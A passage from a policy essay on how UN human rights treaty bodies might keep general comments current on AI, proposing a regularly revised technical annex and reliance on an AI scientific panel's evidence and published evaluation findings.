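Treaty bodies revise general comments, but they have no schedule for it, and the four revisions described here came at least 12 years after the earlier texts. The Committee on the Rights of the Child replaced its 2007 text on juvenile justice in 2019. The Committee against Torture waited 20 years to replace its text on deporting people to places where they risk torture, and the women's committee waited 25 years to update its 1992 text on violence. General Comment 36 replaced the Human Rights Committee's 1982 general comment on the right to life.

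The EU's AI Act requires a review of its list of banned practices, and lawmakers extended the list in the 2026 amendment. A committee could copy this by separating principles from technical guidance. A general comment on privacy could state what governments must do in a text meant to last for decades, and give examples of current AI systems in a short annex that the committee revisits every two years.

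At the Human Rights Committee's pace on General Comment 36, one reading of about 70 paragraphs would have taken about 25 meetings. A ten-paragraph annex would therefore take between three and four meetings for each reading, or about seven for both, which is three and a half working days every two years. Translation and written comments would add several months but little meeting time.

Frequent revision could make the text less useful in court, because a judge would have to work out which version applied at the time of the events. It would also give governments that disliked the original a regular chance to press for weaker wording. Leaving the principles unchanged would limit both problems. Deciding who would write the annex is harder, because most members have little spare time or technical knowledge.

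### Borrowing the scientific panel's evidence

The committees have relied on another body's scientific work before, on climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, published a report on 1.5 degrees of warming in October 2018. The five committees that issued the joint statement in September 2019 used the report as their evidence, so none of them had to assess the science itself.

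The new AI panel could do the same job for a committee writing an annex or a statement. Its findings would be especially useful for showing that a threat to life was foreseeable, because the General Assembly appointed the experts. The United States could point out that it voted against appointing them, but it would still have to explain why their evidence was wrong.

This requires almost nothing of the committees and probably does little to weaken their authority, provided that members explain how the evidence bears on the treaty. But it doesn't give them access to models. The panel reads published research, so if a developer withholds a worrying test result, the panel will probably miss it too.

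The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. A committee with no testing powers of its own could use that material. But the signatories will decide which findings are sensitive, and they set no date for opening the repository.
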